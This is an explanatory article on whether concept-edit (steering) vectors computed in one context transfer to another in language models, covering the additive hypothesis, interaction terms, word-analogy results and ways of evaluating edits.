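# Do Concept-Edit Vectors Transfer Between Contexts in Language Models?

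## What is a concept-edit vector, and what does transfer mean?

A concept-edit vector is the difference between a language model's internal states for two inputs that differ in one attribute, such as the person a question asks about or the programming language a request names. Researchers compute this difference in one setting and add it to the model's state in another. The edit transfers if the output changes as it would have if the input itself had the new attribute. An example that predates today's chatbots is the word-vector sum "king minus man plus woman", in which "woman minus man" is an edit for gender. Adding a concept-edit vector is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding any vector (a steering vector) to its internal states as it runs.

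A successful transfer is evidence that the model represents the attribute the same way across settings, rather than separately in each. The strength of that evidence depends on what one subtracts, where one adds the resulting vector, and what one assumes about the states in between.

### Hidden states, keys and values

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called the token's embedding, then passes these lists through a series of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early model that researchers still use for such work, has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers; Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and lists of 2,048. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state.

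Each layer adds to these lists rather than overwriting them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's hidden state at a given layer as the token's embedding plus the output of every attention and feed-forward block up to that layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward block in each layer transforms every position separately, while the attention block brings in information from earlier positions. According to the course notes *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), the attention block converts the vector of each token up to and including the current one into a form that the residual stream can receive, weights the result by an attention score, and adds it to the stream.

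The layer computes the score by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. The converted vector starts out as the earlier position's value. A position's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay fixed as the text grows, and the software stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. Later tokens can access the earlier text only through these stored keys and values.

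Researchers can add a vector in two places. Adding it to the hidden state at the last word of a prompt changes everything the remaining layers compute from that state. Adding it to the stored keys and values doesn't change the computation that produced them, but it changes the information later tokens receive from them. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, so an edit's effect appears as a change in these probabilities.

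### From one pair of inputs to an average

The simplest edit is the difference between a model's hidden states on two inputs. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gives a model a short list of facts (Alice eats an apple, Bob eats a pear) and records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, once with a question about Alice and once with a question about Bob. Subtracting the Alice state from the Bob state gives an edit that reflects the change of question, but also any other differences due to these particular names and foods. Zhou therefore repeats the subtraction over many lists and takes the mean.

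In a second example, from *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) wanted a vector that turns "treasury" into "bank". They had a model read clues for a guessing game. The clues money, finance, teller and account point to "bank", while money, finance, bonds and reserve point to "treasury". For each pair of lists, they subtracted the model's final-token state for the treasury list from its final-token state for the bank list. They then averaged the differences over the pairs that passed their quality filters, typically about 130 of 500. With matched pairs, this gives the same vector as subtracting the mean treasury state from the mean bank state, which is how most papers write the formula.

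The inputs from which an edit comes are its donors. The input whose state receives it is the recipient. Here the donors are clue lists, and one recipient is the unfinished sentence "The government moved public reserves to the". The intervention itself is one line:

new state = old state + α × edit

where α sets the strength. On sentences of this kind, across 15 target words, a judge model gave the edited completions of Llama-3.1-8B an average of 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 2 (a clear shift to the target word). So the edit carried over from word games to ordinary sentences, though only in part.

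Context means everything in an input except the attribute being edited, including the names, wording, format and earlier conversation. In a good pair, the context is the same on both sides. Wang and colleagues warn that in practice the two sides often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that a difference that recurs in every pair becomes part of the mean. Among other checks, they discarded pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens.

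A same-context edit comes from donors that share the recipient's context. An edit can instead come entirely from donors in other contexts, which Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) call leave-one-context-out in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, where they move edits between programming languages. This second kind is the real test of transfer, because no donor from the recipient's context contributed to the vector.

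### Why context should cancel

Let Z(f, c) be the state that a model produces when the attribute has the value f and the context is c. Z can be a hidden state, as in Zhou's work, or a block of stored keys and values, as in that of Christensen and colleagues; the algebra is the same. The additive hypothesis holds that

Z(f, c) = Z₀ + F(f) + C(c)

Z₀ is the part that all inputs share. F(f) depends on the attribute alone, and C(c) on the context alone. Now change the attribute from f to f∗, keep the context, and subtract:

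Z(f∗, c) − Z(f, c)

= [Z₀ + F(f∗) + C(c)] − [Z₀ + F(f) + C(c)]

= [Z₀ − Z₀] + [F(f∗) − F(f)] + [C(c) − C(c)]

= F(f∗) − F(f)

The shared part drops out because both states contain it. The context drops out because both states come from the same one. Since c is gone from the last line, every context must yield the same edit, and adding it in a new context d lands exactly on the state that the changed input would have produced there:

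Z(f, d) + [F(f∗) − F(f)] = Z₀ + F(f∗) + C(d) = Z(f∗, d)

The size of C does not affect transfer. Edits can transfer without loss between two contexts with very different states, as long as the difference between those states stays the same when the attribute changes. Nobody expects the equality to be exact. Zhou adds an error term, and Christensen and colleagues write "approximately equal".

The residual stream is a sum over blocks, which does not guarantee the sum over attributes that the hypothesis describes. Each block applies a nonlinear function to the whole state, so its output can depend on attribute and context jointly. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language whose statistics they controlled. Even when those statistics were purely additive, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer developed a small non-additive part,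 which a purely linear network cannot do. This part was distinguishable from noise in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### What an interaction leaves behind

The non-additive part needs a term of its own, the interaction:

Z(f, c) = Z₀ + F(f) + C(c) + I(f, c)

I(f, c) is the part of the state specific to the combination of f and c. Houghton and colleagues use the example of "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. A model's state for "walk" as a verb contains something common to all uses of "walk" and something common to all verbs. I is anything left over, which is specific to "walk" as a verb. With this term, the equation fits any set of states, so it can't be false. The additive hypothesis is that I is small.

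Repeat the subtraction in the donors' context c:

edit from c = F(f∗) − F(f) + I(f∗, c) − I(f, c)

The recipient, in context d, needs

change in d = F(f∗) − F(f) + I(f∗, d) − I(f, d)

and the edit therefore misses its target by

[I(f∗, c) − I(f, c)] − [I(f∗, d) − I(f, d)]

If c and d are the same context, this is zero no matter how large the interaction is. A same-context edit can therefore succeed even when the additive hypothesis is badly wrong, so its success is not evidence for or against transfer.

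Suppose that a state consists of just two numbers, and that three of the four combinations are known:

| | Context c | Context d |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute f | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Attribute f∗ | (5, 1) | ? |

The edit from context c is (5, 1) − (2, 1) = (3, 0). Adding it to (2, 4) predicts (5, 4) for the missing state. If the measured state is (5, 4), the four states are additive. If it is (5, 6), the prediction is right in the first number but 2 too low in the second, so the interaction is (0, 2). No choice of F and C can then fit all four states, because changing the attribute moves the second number by 0 in one context and by 2 in the other.

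This calculation puts the whole interaction in one cell of the table, while most papers spread it evenly across all four. *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) varies two attributes, each between two values, and writes the four states as an overall mean plus or minus three vectors, with A for the first attribute, B for the second, and I for the interaction. The edit for the first attribute is then 2(A + I) or 2(A − I), depending on the value of the second, which acts as the context. For the numbers above, A is (1.5, 0.5), B is (0, 2) and I is (0, 0.5), which gives the correct edits, (3, 2) and (3, 0).

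Shu measures the size of an interaction by its share of the total squared length of A, B and I. In the example, the share is 0.25 out of 6.75, or under 4%, but the transferred edit misses by (0, 2) when the change it has to make is (3, 2), an error of more than half the length of the change. The share is low because the context contributes so much to the total, even though it cancels out of the edit. A small interaction share is therefore not enough to show that edits will transfer.

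A large interaction share is a serious warning, and Shu found large shares for colour. The inputs stated facts such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", and Shu measured the output of an attention block halfway up the model, before it was added to the residual stream. The interaction between the two people's colours made up 49% of the total in GPT-2 Small, 65% in Llama-3.2-1B and 82% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For grammatical number, it stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled. When I is longer than A, the edits 2(A + I) and 2(A − I) point in broadly opposite directions, as the colour edits did on average in all three models. A natural explanation is that the models track whether the two colours match. Changing Lina from red to blue creates a match if Niko is blue and destroys one if Niko is red, so the same change would have to move the activations in opposite directions.

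### Why averaging does not help

The standard way to clean up a messy edit is to average over donors. Each donor's state is Z(f, c) plus noise specific to that donor, and averaging N independent donors reduces this noise by a factor of roughly √N. Averaging does not reduce the interaction I(f, c), because it is the same vector in every donor that has attribute f and context c.

Houghton and colleagues divided the occurrences of each word in each grammatical class into two halves, estimated every component separately in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates. Noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it adds almost nothing to the dot product, while systematic effects appear in both halves and remain. In six pretrained models, this method still found an interaction between word and class. For nouns against verbs, the interaction accounted for 10 to 25% of the word-and-class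 structure, more than the 4 to 8% due to class alone. For subjects against objects, the two shares were similar, at 5 to 9% for the interaction and 5 to 10% for class.

Pooling donors from several contexts changes the interaction included in the edit but does not make it match the recipient's. The mean of the two edits in the worked example is (3, 1). Adding it in context c produces (5, 2), where the true state is (5, 1). Adding it in context d produces (5, 5), where the true state is (5, 6), which is still wrong but closer than the result of using the edit from c alone. With a large number of contexts, the interactions may average out and leave a clean estimate of F(f∗) − F(f), but that estimate still lacks the interaction specific to the recipient's context. Christensen and colleagues also note in their appendix that averaging alone does not remove interactions between factors.

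### Readable, shared, used

The claim that a model "has a direction for truth" can mean three things: (1) a probe can read truth from the model's states in every context, (2) the difference between true and false points the same way in every context, or (3) the model's later layers use that direction in the same way in every context. People often conflate these claims. An edit that transfers is evidence for the second and third, while a probe that works in every context supports only the first.

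*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in earlier work by Park and colleagues, who asked whether all pairs for a concept share a subspace, whether a linear classifier can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can modify it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable definition of length and angle can unify these three versions of the hypothesis. However, their theory covers only the last layer, and most edits are made in earlier layers, where each claim needs its own evidence.

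Readability is the weakest of them. In the worked example, the first number is 2 for f and 5 for f∗ in both contexts, so the attribute can be read from it even though the edits (3, 0) and (3, 2) differ. Houghton and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They removed from every state the direction that separates nouns from verbs across all words, then trained a probe (a small classifier that reads an attribute from hidden states) within each word. In the larger of their Pythia models, the probe still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance, so much of the information about class lay along directions that the words did not share.

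An attribute that a probe can read also need not affect the model's output. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered a truth label perfectly, while one fitted on a single kind of context performed far worse. Steering along the direction from the mixture, at strengths up to 8.6% of a state's typical length, had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. The test was hard to pass because the model gave no truthful answers in those trials before steering, so only an increase could have been detected.

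Even where both kinds of direction exist, the best one for reading a concept is rarely the best one for changing it. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, and it works better when it gives little weight to numbers that vary for unrelated reasons. An edit has to move the state to where the other class lies. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between a noise-adjusted probe and the plain difference of means, holding the side effects on neutral text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that separated the classes best raised the target score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530.

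Later layers can also use a shared direction differently in different contexts, so the same edit can have effects of opposite sign. Suppose instead that all four states in the worked example are additive, so that the edit is (3, 0) in both contexts, and that a later layer subtracts 3 from the second number and multiplies the difference by the first number. In context c, where the second number is 1, the edit lowers the layer's output from −4 to −10. In context d, where the second number is 4, it raises the output from 2 to 5.

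Shu reports a reversal of this kind in a real model. Adding the same vector at the same strength to Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the weights unchanged, pushed the choice between two answers one way in prompts whose answers were orange and purple, and the other way in prompts whose answers were red and blue. The effects were only a few thousandths of a unit on the model's raw output scores, and the sign did not flip in Llama-3.2-1B. The two sets of prompts may also not have shared the direction. In a related test, Shu checked whether a direction from the simpler prompts could still tell matching from non-matching attributes in prompts with varied vocabulary. Accuracy in Qwen was only 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The reversal shows that one vector can have opposite effects in two contexts, but it doesn't show whether the model stores the relation differently in those contexts or reads it differently.

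## What did word analogies show about reusable difference vectors?

The first difference vectors that researchers moved between contexts came from word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, fitted so that words with similar neighbours in a large body of text get similar lists. Programs such as word2vec give each word one vector for all its uses, so the context is the rest of the word's meaning rather than a surrounding sentence or prompt. In "king minus man plus woman", the donors are "man" and "woman", and the recipient is "king", whose meaning includes royalty while theirs does not.

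### The offset method

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced the method in 2013 to answer questions of the form "a is to a∗ as b is to what?" For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the expected answer, b∗, is "queen". The offset a∗ − a is an edit from one pair of donors, and the method adds it to b. The sum almost never coincides with the vector of a word, so the answer is the word x that maximises

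cos(x, a∗ − a + b)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Any interaction makes the sum miss b∗ by

(a∗ − a + b) − b∗ = (a∗ − a) − (b∗ − b)

This is the donors' edit minus the edit that the recipient needed.

High scores seemed to show that the misses were small. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The offset method, choosing from about 190,000 words, correctly answered 54% of a set of 8,000 grammatical questions and 63% of a mixed set of about 19,500.

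Levy and Goldberg also rewrote the scoring rule in a way that makes these results less impressive. If all word vectors have length 1, as in Mikolov's experiments, each cosine between two words is a dot product, and the length of the sum is the same for every candidate x. Maximising the cosine above is then the same as maximising

cos(x, b) + cos(x, a∗) − cos(x, a)

This expression selects a word that resembles b and a∗ and does not resemble a. It does not directly compare one offset with another, and a single large term can decide the outcome. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method returned Mosul, which scored 0.75, instead of Iraq, which scored 0.66. Iraq was slightly more similar to England, but Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad.

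A more direct test is to choose the x for which x − b points in the same direction as a∗ − a. With this rule, accuracy fell to 9% and 15%. The rule ignores distance and can select a feminine word that has nothing to do with kings, so the low accuracy does not prove that the offsets point in different directions. On a third dataset, where the candidates were already related word pairs, the direction rule scored 45% and the offset rule 38%. Offsets carry information about the relation, but finding the answer in a full vocabulary also depends heavily on the answer being close to b.

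### Right answers without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the score comes from closeness alone. One baseline ignored a and a∗ and returned the nearest neighbour of b. Another searched near a∗ + b, without subtracting a. A third subtracted the offset from b instead of adding it. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was the right answer 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset gave the right answer 45% of the time.

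For example, suppose that "scream" is at (10, 1), "screaming" is at (10, 3) and the next closest word is at (10, 9). The correct edit is then (0, 2). If the offset taken from another verb is (0, −1), it points the wrong way, and adding it to "scream" gives (10, 0). The nearest word to that point is "scream" itself. The scorer excludes "scream", so the nearest remaining word is "screaming" and the answer counts as correct.

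The full method still beat the baselines in all 14 of Linzen's categories, so the offset did contribute something. How much it contributed depended on the embeddings. Linzen compared three versions of word2vec that differed mainly in how many words on either side counted as a word's neighbours:

| Neighbours on each side | Full method | Near a∗ + b | Near b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
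| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

Subtracting *a* is supposed to cancel the donors' context. Doing so raised the score by 41 percentage points in the version with the narrowest window and by 26 in the version with the widest. The narrowest-window version therefore offered the most evidence of reusable offsets, even though it had the lowest score.

Linzen also reversed each question, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" If the original sum misses "screaming" by a vector m, the reversed sum misses "scream" by −m. Both errors are the same length, so a large change in accuracy has to come from the words around the target. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, but from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Across categories, these changes correlated at 0.72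 with the changes in the accuracy of the baseline that looked only for the nearest neighbour of the third word in the question.

The relation between cities and states cannot be exactly additive in any embedding that gives cities in the same state different vectors. If every city differed from its state by the same offset, Chicago and every other city in Illinois would have the same vector.

### Excluding the question words

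All these scores depend on the usual practice of removing a, a∗ and b from the candidates before looking for the nearest word. When Linzen put them back, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a∗ in another 5%, so it was the right answer in at most 2%.

This result says something about the size of the edit. Write v for the offset and w for the change that would take b to b∗. When all word vectors have the same length, b ranks above b∗ exactly when

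v · w < ½ (w · w)

The offset covers less than half the required change, measured along the direction of that change. On vectors of this kind, a 93% share for b means that the donors' edit covered at most half the required change in the great majority of questions.

Linzen grants that a person answering an analogy would also leave out the three words in the question. The objection is that a rule built into the scorer is not evidence about how the vectors are arranged. This matters for concept-edit vectors because the original answer normally remains available when researchers edit a running language model, so an edit that covers less than half of the distance may leave the output unchanged.

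### Where the error comes from

Word2vec's training involves no analogies, so it is not obvious why offsets should line up at all. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, derive the effect from the statistics of text. Their starting point is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

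Each word has a profile, consisting of its PMI with every word in the vocabulary. A word2vec vector is approximately a compressed version of this profile. For any nearby word c, Allen and Hospedales show that

PMI(queen, c) − [PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c)]

= paraphrase error + conditional independence error − independence error

The paraphrase error is

log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ]

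It is zero if c is as likely to appear near "queen" and "man" together as near "king" and "woman" together. When it is small for every c, the two pairs have nearly the same surrounding words, and Allen and Hospedales call them paraphrases of each other.

The other two errors arise because adding profiles treats the words in a pair as if they occurred independently. The conditional independence error is

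log [ p(king, woman | c) / (p(king | c) p(woman | c)) ] − log [ p(queen, man | c) / (p(queen | c) p(man | c)) ]

It compares how strongly the words in each pair tend to occur together near c. The independence error is the same expression without the condition on c, so it has the same value for every word c in the vocabulary. In both errors, the terms for the two pairs cancel if "king" and "woman" depart from independence in the same way as "queen" and "man", even if the departure is large.

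The left-hand side of the equation is the miss with its sign reversed, so the three errors together are the interaction, expressed in word counts. On this account, an offset transfers well between two words if writers use the two pairs in parallel ways, and transfer should vary across relations and words. Levy and Goldberg's results fit this explanation. With a scoring rule that multiplied similarities instead of adding them, accuracy on the mixed questions was 68% for vectors built directly from positive PMI values, without a neural network, and 67% for word2vec vectors.

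Allen and Hospedales assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compressing the profiles from a full vocabulary to a few hundred numbers roughly preserves sums. They also point out that a small miss does not guarantee a paraphrase, because the errors can cancel by chance or disappear in the compression.

### From words to sentences

Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, put word pairs into sentences, such as "I'm not sure if they can travel to Havana" and the same sentence with "Cuba". They then applied the offset method to vectors for whole sentences. The simplest such vector is the average of the sentence's word vectors. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the surrounding words and leaves only the difference between the vectors for "Cuba" and "Havana", divided by the number of words. The discrete cosine transform, which compresses a sequence of word vectors by a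 fixed formula, is almost as simple. In the neural language models BERT and XLNet, every word's vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so the surrounding words are not guaranteed to cancel.

| Sentence vector | All, question sentences excluded | All, not excluded | Meaning, excluded | Grammar, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 82% | 41% | 75% | 90% |
| Discrete cosine transform | 89% | 52% | 85% | 93% |
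| BERT-Large | 66% | 24% | 49% | 86% |
| XLNet-Large | 24% | 1% | 3% | 47% |

Of the contextual models, only BERT came close to the simple methods, and only on grammatical relations such as plurals and comparatives. The contextual models were all far behind on relations of meaning, such as capitals and currencies. At the time, they were outperforming older methods on most language tasks, so their poor results here did not reflect a general weakness.

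Zhu and de Melo also tested relations between whole sentences, with a short list of candidate answers designed to mislead. In one negation question, the sentence was "There is no boy hitting the football" and the right answer was "A boy is hitting the football". The wrong candidates included "A boy is not hitting the football" and versions with missing, masked or reordered words. RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, scored 46%, and the discrete cosine transform scored 59%. Six variants of Sentence-BERT, a family of models tuned to produce good sentence vectors, all scored below 1%, compared with about 17% for guessing among six candidates.

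A score this far below chance means that the method systematically chose another candidate. Zhu and de Melo report that most models were misled by the candidate with "not", which means the same as the question sentence. As with Linzen's 93%, the offset probably barely moved the recipient, and although the scorer had excluded the question sentence, this paraphrase of it was still on the list. Results for entailment, where one sentence follows from another, were more mixed. RoBERTa-Base reached 87%, but the larger version of the same model reached only 58%.

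### Rebuilding combinations that were left out

An analogy takes its edit from one pair of donors, but Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used all the available data at once in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They took 2,458 sentences from a dialogue dataset, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark is labelled with location, theatre name and genre. The labels occurred in 90 combinations, and Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each combination.

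They then left out one combination and fitted a vector for every concept, so that sums of concept vectors matched the remaining 89 averages as closely as possible. They predicted the missing combination's average by adding up its concept vectors, then compared the prediction with the true average. They repeated this for every combination. As a control, they ran the whole procedure 100 more times with shuffled labels, so that each set of concepts was paired with the wrong sentences.

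| Source of sentence vectors | Cosine with true vector | Cosine, shuffled | True vector among 5 nearest | Among 5 nearest, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama's predictions had the highest cosines, but a prediction from the wrong labels already scored 0.82 (the shuffled column) because all of Llama's sentence vectors point in roughly similar directions. A raw cosine therefore means little. The retrieval scores are more informative, and they show that sums of concept vectors carry over to combinations left out of the fit.

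It is less clear that the models learned this structure. Guo and colleagues ran the same test on versions of BERT saved at different points in training. Before training, when the weights were random, the cosine was 0.988 with both the right labels and shuffled ones, which they take as a sign that the structure emerges during training. But the untrained network already placed the true vector among the five nearest 44% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffled labels. After a million training steps, the figure for the right labels was again 44%. Sentences that share concepts also share words, and even a random network probably gives similar vectors to sentences with similar words. The shuffled control rules out chance but not this overlap. A counterpart to Linzen's baselines, such as guessing the most similar combination in the fit, would be a harder comparison.

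Single words did worse when Guo and colleagues rebuilt word2vec vectors for 278 words, such as "weightily", from a root and its suffixes. The average cosine with the true vector was 0.44, which was better than every shuffled run but left much of each vector unexplained. *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) similarly found approximate but not exact structure in word2vec and GloVe. A threshold could separate members from non-members for most predicates, but no fixed linear formula returned exact truth values for any of them.

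### Analogies inside a language model

A model's hidden state for a word such as "boat" reflects the word's spelling, first letter and rhymes as well as its meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this other information interferes with analogies, and tested whether they could filter it out.

Their filter consists of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Each head has a value matrix V, which extracts some of the information in a hidden state, and an output matrix O, which prepares that information for the residual stream. The product OV therefore describes what a head would copy from a state if it attended only to that state. Feucht and colleagues had earlier found two kinds of copying heads, and *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) describes how. The model reads "cardinals"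 as two tokens, "card" and "inals". They took each head's output while the model was copying this word and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. Heads that made "card" more likely as the next token were token heads, which copy literal text. The concept heads, which seem to carry the word as a whole, made "inals" more likely one step later.

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads to make a "concept lens", multiplied each hidden state by it, and did the analogy arithmetic on the results. For capital-city analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, accuracy was 80% with the lens and 47% on raw hidden states. The lens matched the model's own accuracy on capitals when it answered after seeing five examples. For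 changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding", a lens made from token heads worked better. Its accuracy was around 80%, compared with around 30% for raw states.

The lens is a fixed matrix L, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so

L(a∗) − L(a) + L(b) − L(b∗) = L(a∗ − a + b − b∗)

The lens can improve analogies only by shrinking the miss by more than it shrinks the distances between different words, so the improvement suggests that much of the interaction in the raw states lies in directions that have little effect on these heads' output. The researchers had chosen the heads for their role in copying, not for their effect on analogies, and a lens made from all the model's heads did worse on most tasks. Reducing the concept lens from 4,096 dimensions to its 256 strongest neither helped nor hurt.

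These accuracies are not comparable with Linzen's. The candidates were only the words in the same task, not a whole vocabulary, which makes the test easier, but they included the question words, which makes it harder. When the method failed, its answer was often one of the question words. The method failed altogether on some relations. It has to fail on opposites, because an offset that turns "possible" into "impossible" and also "impossible" into "possible" would equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. Matching a letter to the words that begin with it fails for the same reason as matching states to cities.

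Feucht and colleagues did their arithmetic on recorded states, without adding the results back into the model. Separate evidence suggests that models carry out similar additions themselves. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters as they completed patterns such as "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to Beijing". They found that for capitals, uppercasing and past tenses, feed-forward blocks sometimes performed a key part of the computation by adding a simple vector to the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues speculate that these vectors may be the same as the offsets they found with the concept lens.

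## How can one tell whether an edit worked?

An edit to a language model's hidden state is harder to score than a word analogy, where one only has to check whether the sum lands nearest to the right word, such as "queen". The edit's effect depends on what later layers do with the edited state. Researchers compare edits from different contexts, apply a trained probe to the edited state, measure the model's next-token predictions, or have the model write a complete answer and test it. The first two methods examine only hidden states, so they cannot show that the model's behaviour would change. The last two can, but they reveal less about what changed inside the model.

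### Agreement between edits

The simplest comparison is the cosine between two edits for the same attribute, u from context c and v from context d:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The edits (3, 0) and (3, 2) from the two-number example have a cosine of 0.83. Two random vectors of 2,048 numbers usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.3 would be far above chance, but an edit with that cosine to the required one would still be poor. If edits u and v are equally long, adding u where v was needed misses the target by √(2 − 2 cos(u, v)) times their length. At a cosine of 0.9, the error is 45% of the required change. At 0.5, it is 100%, so the edited state is as far from the target as the unedited state was.

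The parallelism score extends this comparison to any number of contexts. One computes an edit in each context from the mean states there, then averages the cosine over all pairs of these edits.

A different test, cross-condition generalization, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the attribute values in some contexts, then measures its accuracy in contexts left out of training.

These two measures can disagree in either direction, because cross-condition generalization depends on where the states lie, while an edit depends only on the difference between them. In the two-number example, a classifier fitted in context c, with its boundary at 3.5 in the first number, also works in context d, even though the edits differ. Suppose instead that the states in d were (12, 4) and (15, 4). The edit would be (3, 0) in both contexts and would transfer exactly, but the classifier would put both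 states in d on the same side of its boundary and be right only half the time.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to 11 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read the running record of a game. On every trial, one of four made-up words such as "baf" appeared, and the correct response, "left" or "right", earned $25 or $5. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct response to all four words flipped without warning. A player who has understood the game can reverse every response after a single failure, while one who has memorised the words separately has to relearn each of them.

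Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions per model and separated those in which the model made this inference from those in which it did not. They call the rule in force the "context", but for an edit that switches the rule, the rule is the attribute and the made-up word is part of the context. Their results for hidden states just before the response were as follows:

| | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
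|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier for the rule | 79% | 86% |
| The same, tested on words left out of the fit | 75% | 85% |
| Parallelism of rule changes across words | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Parallelism of word changes across rules | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Even in the successful sessions, a classifier for the rule carried over to new words much better than an edit probably would. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.5 means that a rule edit taken from one word and applied to another would miss its target by the full length of the change the second word needed, if the two changes are equally long. The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because noise from the limited number of trials behind each mean lowers the cosine. Edits that change one word to another should transfer between rules almost without loss.

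The difference between the two groups of sessions is also hard to interpret, because model size may explain part of it. In larger models, inference was more common and the rule was easier to decode. Zeng and Wang therefore trained the models in two ways. Fine-tuning on records of the game raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%, and the parallelism of the rule, measured on a broader set of conditions, from 0.48 to 0.64. In the other experiment, they trained the models only to make such difference vectors parallel, not to predict text, and the share rose from 16% to 43%. This suggests that parallel changes help the model to generalise. However, the training sorted states by the correct response, so it may also have taught the models something about the answers. Zeng and Wang did not add a difference vector from one word to a state for another in either experiment.

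Other geometric measures are less directly related to edits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama-3-70B descriptions of objects, preceded by varying numbers of worked examples, and had it name the objects. For each set of examples, they computed a table of similarities between every pair of objects' hidden states. The correlation with the table for 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, so the relations between objects were stable across these contexts. But two contexts can have identical similarity tables even if their edits are at right angles, because rotating every state in one context by 90 degrees preserves the similarities while turning an edit of (3, 0) into (0, 3).

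### What a trained probe can miss

Applying a probe to the edited state at least involves the edit itself. In the two-number example, suppose that a probe reads only the first number, and that the model's later layers produce the new behaviour only if the two numbers add up to more than 10:

| State in context d | Probe: is the first number above 3.5? | Model: is the sum above 10? |
|---|---|---|
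| Unedited, (2, 4) | No | No (6) |
| Edited, (5, 4) | Yes | No (9) |
| True target, (5, 6) | Yes | Yes (11) |

The probe indicates that the edit worked, but the model's behaviour stays the same. Although the probe classifies every real state correctly, it doesn't measure what the model's behaviour depends on.

A linear probe can also count an edit as successful simply because of how the edit was built. The probe gives a state z the score w · z + b and classifies it as having the new value if the score is high enough. Adding an edit e at strength α raises the score by α(w · e). If e is the difference between the donors' means and the probe separates those means, w · e is positive. A large enough α will then make the probe detect the new value in any recipient, regardless of how the model uses the state. Training the probe on inputs other than the edit's donors keeps it from fitting the donors'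 noise, but any linear probe that has learned the same contrast is still likely to have a positive w · e.

The probe's weights are also a poor guide to the edit, as Sadeghi and Becker's results suggested. Suppose the first number in a state is the attribute plus noise, and the second is the same noise. The class means then differ only in the first number, but the best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Its weights are (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference between the class means.

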